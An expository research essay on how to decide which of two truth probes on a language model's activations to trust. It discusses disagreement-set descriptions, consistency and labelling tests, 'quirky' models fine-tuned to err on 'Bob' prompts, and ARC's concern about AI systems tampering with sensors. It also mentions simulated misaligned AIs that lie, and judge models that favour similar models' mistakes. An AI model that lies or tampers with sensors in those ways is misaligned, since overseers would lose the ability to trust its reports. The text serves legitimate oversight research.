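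The disputed statements that no description fits may matter more than the rest. If the probes disagree on negated statements, a person can usually avoid the problem by phrasing her question without negation. But suppose that 8 of the 10 disputed affirmative statements are claims that a new drug is safe, as are 12 of the 490 agreed affirmative statements, and that no negated statement is about drugs. The probes then disagree on 8 of the 20 statements about drug safety, or 40%, and drug safety may be what she wants to use them for.

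The original search would almost certainly miss the drug-safety pattern. Statements about drug safety make up 3.2% of the disagreement set and 1.6% of the agreement set, a validity of 0.016, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. After the researcher removes the negated statements from both sets, the shares become 80% and 2.4%, and the validity rises to 0.78. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, even with only 10 disputed statements left.

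Repeating the search on the residue is therefore worthwhile. But if the verifier misses one negation in ten, 24 negated statements stay in the residue and outnumber its 10 affirmative ones, so the second search will probably report negation again. A text search for negation words would avoid most of these misses, and a person can read all 34 statements in the residue. Each new round also tests more candidate descriptions, which count towards the correction for multiple testing.

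Ten statements are also too few to split into an exploration half and a validation half. The researcher could run the probes on 10,000 new affirmative statements. If the probes disagree on 2% of them, that would yield about 200 disputed statements. If some of these are disputed only because a probe's score is close to its threshold, a confidence margin will remove most of them.

Pope and colleagues use a milder version of this idea. Their software can periodically summarize the themes of earlier hypotheses and ask the proposer to look for something else. This reduces repetition but leaves the texts unchanged. In the running example, a random sample of 20 disputed statements contains fewer than one affirmative statement on average, so the proposer would have little chance of noticing the drugs, whatever its instructions. Removing the statements that a description already covers works better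 when one property dominates.

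## What a person can conclude from a description without labelling the items

Suppose that "contains a negation" has held up on new statements, and that adding "not" to a statement does make the probes disagree. The researcher still has to decide which probe to use on questions that nobody can answer. An argument that leads from the description to a choice would go as follows:

1. The description fits most of the disagreement set and much less of the agreement set.
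2. The property it names has nothing to do with whether a statement is true.
3. So at least one of the probes responds to something other than truth.
4. Further evidence shows which probe that is.
5. So the other probe is the better one to use on statements that nobody can label.

The argument depends on the further evidence because the description shows only where the probes disagree, not which one is right. If the researcher swapped the names of A and B, the disagreement set would contain the same statements, and "contains a negation" would still fit 96% of them.

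A description of the statements on which two truth probes disagree does not by itself show that either probe responds to something other than truth. When the probes give opposite verdicts on a statement with a definite answer, one of them is wrong. The description adds that these errors fall in a class a person can recognize, but the wrong probe may not be measuring the property that defines the class. For example, if a model's activations separate true from false statements less clearly when the statements are long, two good truth probes will both make more mistakes on long statements, and often different ones. "Is long" would then describe where both probes are weak. Most such disagreements should lie close to a probe's decision threshold, so requiring a confidence margin would remove them. A disagreement that remains under a large margin is more likely to mean that the probes measure different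 things.

### Whether the property is irrelevant to truth

A person can often judge whether a property bears on truth without knowing any answers. Whether "47 + 12 = 59" is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a truth probe should ignore the writer's name. Negation reverses the truth of a statement, so a probe that ignores "not" or treats all negated statements as false is suspect. Other properties are evidence about truth. A claim that most people believe is more likely to be true than one that most people reject, so a probe that favours popular claims may be making a reasonable guess. The second step of the argument is therefore too strict. The researcher needs to know how the correct verdict changes when the property changes.

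There is good evidence that such judgments can be useful. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so profession and gender fit the labels equally well, much as two candidate probes fit the same evidence. Tests on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, showed that the classifier had mostly learned gender.

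Their remedy, SHIFT, used no labels that separate profession from gender. They first estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training set, which gave a list of 67 features. For each feature, they examined the passages of general text on which it fired most strongly and the words it made the model more likely to write. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

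| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Profession accuracy was also 88.5% when the researchers instead used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, so human judgment did about as well as labels on this measure.

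The task made this kind of judgment easy, since gender is simple to recognize and clearly has nothing to do with being a professor. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* makes a similar criticism. It reports that, on a different model, deleting gender-related words from the biased training set gave 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data. One reply was that a researcher can delete only the words she already suspects, while reading the features can reveal a problem she hadn't noticed. Finding unnoticed problems is also the main reason to describe where two probes disagree.

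Finding out which features a classifier should not use doesn't guarantee that the rest of it works well. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models, Gemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Removing the features lowered gender accuracy from almost 80% to about 52%, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8% on the smaller model and from 70.8% to 77.1% on the larger one. After retraining on the biased biographies, profession accuracy reached 94.2% and 96.0%.

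Given two truth probes, a researcher could list the features that contribute most to each probe's score and check whether one list has more features irrelevant to truth. Samuel Marks, the first author, expected this to fail in the case that matters most here, where one classifier tracks truth and the other tracks what smart people think is true. The second classifier might rely on a feature for "true according to smart humans", and telling that feature apart from one for "true" could be as hard as the original problem. Another researcher pointed out that some features would still be suspicious, such as one for how smart the person asking the question is, if the classifier used it to decide on the answer.

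### Tests that need no answers

When the description names a property irrelevant to truth, the simplest test is to change that property and see which probe's verdict changes. If changing the name of the person in the prompt flips A's verdict on a sum from correct to incorrect but leaves B's the same, A is the probe to suspect. The edit test in the previous section already produces these verdicts, so the researcher only has to look at each probe separately.

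A truth probe should call exactly one of a statement and its negation true, so a researcher can count the pairs on which a probe fails without knowing whether any of the statements is true. Suppose that in the running example each of the 500 negated statements is the negation of one of the 500 affirmative ones. If B is right about everything, it passes on all 500 pairs. A is wrong about 240 negated statements and 10 affirmative ones. It fails on every pair in which it is wrong about only one statement, which is between 230 and 250 pairs.

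This consistency test can rule a probe out, but passing it is weak evidence. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can produce perfectly consistent verdicts, and a probe for what most people believe would pass too. If both probes come from contrast-consistent search, they should pass almost automatically, because they were trained to be consistent. The researcher could add other rules of logic, for example that "P and Q" can't be true when P is false. This would catch more bad probes, but probably not one that tracks somebody's coherent point of view.

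Burns suggested a way to tell the feature that represents what a human would say from the one that represents what the model itself believes. On questions so hard that only a superhuman model can answer them, he expected the human feature to give a probability near 50% and the model's belief to be confident. By this test, one would keep the probe that is more confident on these questions.

The test works only if people are unsure about the questions they can't answer, and often they aren't. A probe for human opinion could be very confident on a question that most people get wrong. A probe for something irrelevant, such as the presence of the word "not", would also be confident on hard questions. Training can affect confidence too. The CCS loss penalizes probabilities near 50% on every training question, including hard ones, so two CCS probes could both look confident whatever they track.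 Probes fitted to easy labelled statements avoid this problem, but their low confidence on hard statements might mean only that those statements are unlike the training data. The researcher would also have to run this test before applying a confidence margin, because the margin discards every statement on which either probe is unsure.

Burns proposed a different test for telling the model's belief from what the model thinks a misaligned AI system would say. Both would be confident on hard questions, but the simulated system lies exactly when the two features disagree, and Burns guessed that it would have to represent the fact that it is lying. If so, its internal state should predict the disagreements better than the internal state behind the honest answer does. This test is hard to apply to two linear probes that read the same activation, because there is only one internal state and the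 formula from the section on the geometry of two probes predicts every disagreement from it. The researcher would need to prompt the model to play each role and compare the activations. Burns called his proposals rough sketches and expected some of his assumptions to be wrong. Neither test appears to have been tried on two rival truth probes.

How the researcher obtained a probe is also weak evidence, because methods that learn without labels tend to find whatever is most prominent. Canavan and colleagues found that even when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, the labels from nearly every method matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. If the description names something prominent, such as toxicity, and the verdicts of a probe trained without labels follow it, that probe deserves more suspicion.

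### How many labels it takes

A few trusted labels are usually better evidence than any of these tests. Useful labels can exist even when the candidate probes agree on all the existing evidence, because people have checked far fewer statements than they could check. If the existing evidence contains only affirmative statements, a researcher can use the description "contains a negation" to write fifty negated statements whose truth she knows.

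Only labels on statements where the two probes disagree help a person choose between them. If the probes disagree on 25% of statements, 20 labels on randomly chosen statements will include five useful ones on average, with a 9% chance of two or fewer. It is better to run the probes first and label only statements on which they disagree, because then every label is useful.

Suppose that the better probe is right about 95% of the disputed statements in the described class. The other probe is then right about 5%, because exactly one of them is right each time. If the researcher labels five disputed statements and chooses the probe that is right about most of them, the chance of choosing the better one is

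10(0.95)³(0.05)² + 5(0.95)⁴(0.05) + (0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.999

The three terms are the chances that it is right about exactly three, four and five of the statements. The number of labels needed rises quickly when the better probe's lead is smaller:

| Share of disputed statements the better probe gets right | Chance that a majority of five labels picks it | Labels needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 3 |
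| 90% | 99.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 13 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 31 |
| 60% | 68.3% | about 130 |

The size of the majority also matters. If one probe were right about 95% of the disputed statements, a three-to-two split among five of them would happen only about 2% of the time. A researcher who gets that result has reason to suspect that each probe is right about part of the class, and to look for a narrower description before choosing a probe.

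The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which language models are much better than people, and reports that the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. With such labels, the chance that one label favours the better probe falls from 95% to 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59%, and the chance that a majority of five picks it falls to about 67%. More than 160 labels would be needed to get back to 99%. These figures also assume that the labelling errors are unrelated to the probes. If probe A tracks what people believe, people's errors will tend to favour A, and more labels would make the wrong choice look more certain.

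### When easy and hard members of the class differ

Even if every label is correct, people can label only the statements they can judge, and the last step of the argument extends the result to statements they can't. Suppose that of the 240 disputed negated statements in the running example, 60 are easy and nobody can label the other 180. B is right about 57 of the easy ones (95%) but only 36 of the hard ones (20%). Five labels on easy statements would favour B more than 99% of the time. Across the whole class, though, B is right about 93 statements (39%) and A about 147 (61%), so choosing B would be a mistake that even labelling all 60 easy statements would not reveal.

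One safeguard is to label disputed statements of varying difficulty and check whether B's accuracy falls as they get harder. If B is right about 95% of the easiest statements, 85% of those that need a reference book and 70% of those that need an expert, it would be unwise to assume that B does well on those that no expert can answer. If its accuracy stays near 95% throughout, the assumption is more reasonable, though still unproven.

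The best evidence that probes trained on easy questions can also work on hard ones comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They made 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each, for 96 models in total. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, the "Bob" answers treat a sum as right if its first digit is one too high, so 123 + 456 = 679 counts as true.

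On the Alice prompts, the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe trained on those prompts might learn either one. Mallen and colleagues tested which one the probes had learned by running them on Bob prompts. Middle-layer probes mostly still gave the correct answer, but late-layer probes sometimes matched the model's mistaken output. A middle-layer probe and a late-layer probe could therefore look equally good on Alice prompts and disagree on Bob prompts. Mallen and colleagues didn't search for a description of the inputs on which the probes disagree, but "mentions Bob" would have been the right one.

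The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0 was the AUROC of a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes and 1 was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice prompts. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice prompts and tested on Bob prompts. When the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 on a scale from 0.53 to 0.87. The result varied between datasets, from 92% on questions about hemispheres and on the sentiment of reviews to 40% on science exam questions.

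This gives limited support to the last step of the argument. "Hard" meant smaller cities, larger numbers or questions that other language models found difficult, and the researchers knew every answer. The models also learned their mistakes through fine-tuning, and mistakes learned from ordinary training text may not show up mainly in late layers.

Mallen and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing a layer without labels from Bob prompts. The rule picks the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over guessing, on the kind of data it was trained on, is at least 95% of the best layer's advantage. If two candidate probes differ only in layer, this rule is a reason to prefer the earlier one. The researchers adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers do better in these experiments, so it needs testing on other models.

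Including the hard questions in training did not help. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including those on Bob prompts. A related method that uses principal component analysis fell from 54% to 36%. But these two methods rarely ended up following the model's output instead of the truth, so their accuracy on familiar questions was a good guide to their accuracy on new ones. Supervised probes with the same accuracy on familiar questions could do very well or very badly on new ones. Being able to predict how a probe will transfer is useful when nobody can check the result.

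### Five descriptions

How much of the argument works depends heavily on the description.

"Contains a negation" is the easiest description to draw conclusions from. Negating a statement should flip its truth value, so a researcher can test both probes for consistency without labels. She can also write as many easy examples as she likes. She still wouldn't know whether the results hold for every topic.

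When the description is "is about a company", checking for consistency won't show which probe is wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' Alice experiment, both kinds of probe gave consistent answers, and only the prompt shows which to suspect. Someone who had only the description might suspect the wrong probe. One probe could disagree with the other about companies because it had learned to discount advertising, which would make it the better one. In this case it is easiest to label five disputed texts.

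If the description is "mentions Bob", a researcher can swap the names in the addition questions of Mallen and colleagues and reject whichever probe changes its verdict. The same test could reject a correct probe on some of their other datasets, which use wording such as "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?" The name is part of that question, so the right answer may differ for Alice and Bob. The researcher should read a few of the disputed texts before deciding that a property is irrelevant.

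The description "states a popular misconception" implies that the probe calling such inputs true is wrong, because misconceptions are false by definition. But nobody can apply it to questions whose answers people don't know. "States something that most people believe" is easier to check, but it doesn't settle which probe is right, since popular beliefs are often true. The researcher can instead collect misconceptions that experts have already refuted. If probe A calls most of them true and probe B calls most of them false, A probably tracks popular opinion, and it is reasonable to distrust A on popular claims that nobody has settled yet.

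**"Is research-level mathematics"** is the hardest case because the class has no easy members. School mathematics is a different class, and the probes may agree on it. The researcher can rule out a probe that gives inconsistent verdicts on a conjecture and its negation, and Burns's confidence test might favour one of the two, though it has the weaknesses already described. Otherwise she can record both probes' verdicts on open conjectures and get a trusted label whenever mathematicians prove or refute one on which the probes disagree. By the table above, five such labels could be enough if one probe is much better than the other, although the conjectures that people settle first are probably the easier ones.

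### When neither probe can tell

Choosing the better of two probes doesn't help much if both are bad. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that work even in the worst case, has asked whether the information needed to tell a true claim from a convincing false one is always available. Its main concern is an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. The sensors may show happy people because people are happy, or because somebody has tampered with them. ARC hopes that when a model predicts the same reading for different reasons like these, there is an efficient way to tell from the model's internal state which reason applies.

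ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the doubt with a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a. Primes always pass. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a, but almost all others fail for some a. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A person who defined "prime" as "passes this test" would be right nearly all the time and would have no sign that 561 is different.

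Better tests for primes exist, and ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. But people used the simple test for many years before anyone found a better one, and the simple test doesn't show how to build the better ones. The author put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

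Two linear probes are easy to tell apart, so ARC's doubt is about telling true claims from false ones. If a model cannot separate true claims from a certain kind of convincing falsehood, no probe of its activations can either, and A and B will both be wrong about some of these claims. ARC argues that interpretability tools would not help, because they can't find a distinction that no efficient algorithm can make. The probes may even agree on such claims, in which case the disagreement set would not include them.

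*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives a much simpler example of a concept that a model has no way of finding. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. If a model has no salient notion of truth for some class of statements, a search for truth probes will still return probes, but they will track something else.

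ARC suggests a few alternatives if its hope fails. One is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly would be easier. Another is to make accidental tampering nearly impossible and then show that an AI system that tampers deliberately must be able to recognize what it is doing. For truth probes, the closest equivalent to better sensors is probably more independent ways of checking statements. Marks was more optimistic about cases in which the bad mechanism relies on something conspicuous. For example, a classifier that is fooled by camera tampering has to take the cameras into account, which a classifier that tracks what really happened need not do, and a person could notice this difference from a list of features.

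### When the describing model makes the same mistakes

If the proposer and the verifier have the same false beliefs as the probed model, they may steer the researcher towards the wrong probe.

Good evidence shows that language models favour other models that make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured similarity by how often two models agreed, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so agreement at that level is not evidence of shared mistakes. A judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it judged, at 0.84 on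 average. Part of this was due to accuracy, since better models are more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model that was more accurate.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Having a different developer's model write the description should still help, but perhaps less than one would hope, and less with each generation.

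The danger is greatest when the describing model has to judge truth, either because the researcher uses it to label disputed statements or because the description depends on what is true. Suppose that A and the describing model both classify a medical myth as true, and B classifies it as false. Given the statements that A labels true and B labels false, the describing model proposes "states a well-established medical fact". The verifier, trained on similar text, confirms this description. The researcher then concludes that B rejects established facts, and discards B even though it is the better probe.

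When a text search can confirm a description, such as "contains a negation", the describing model can't turn a false belief into evidence for one of the probes, though it might still overlook a property that it has learned to ignore. For a description like "states a well-established medical fact", the researcher can look up ten of the statements herself. This would expose a myth that the model believes if medical references cover it. Otherwise, she should treat the description as the model's opinion.
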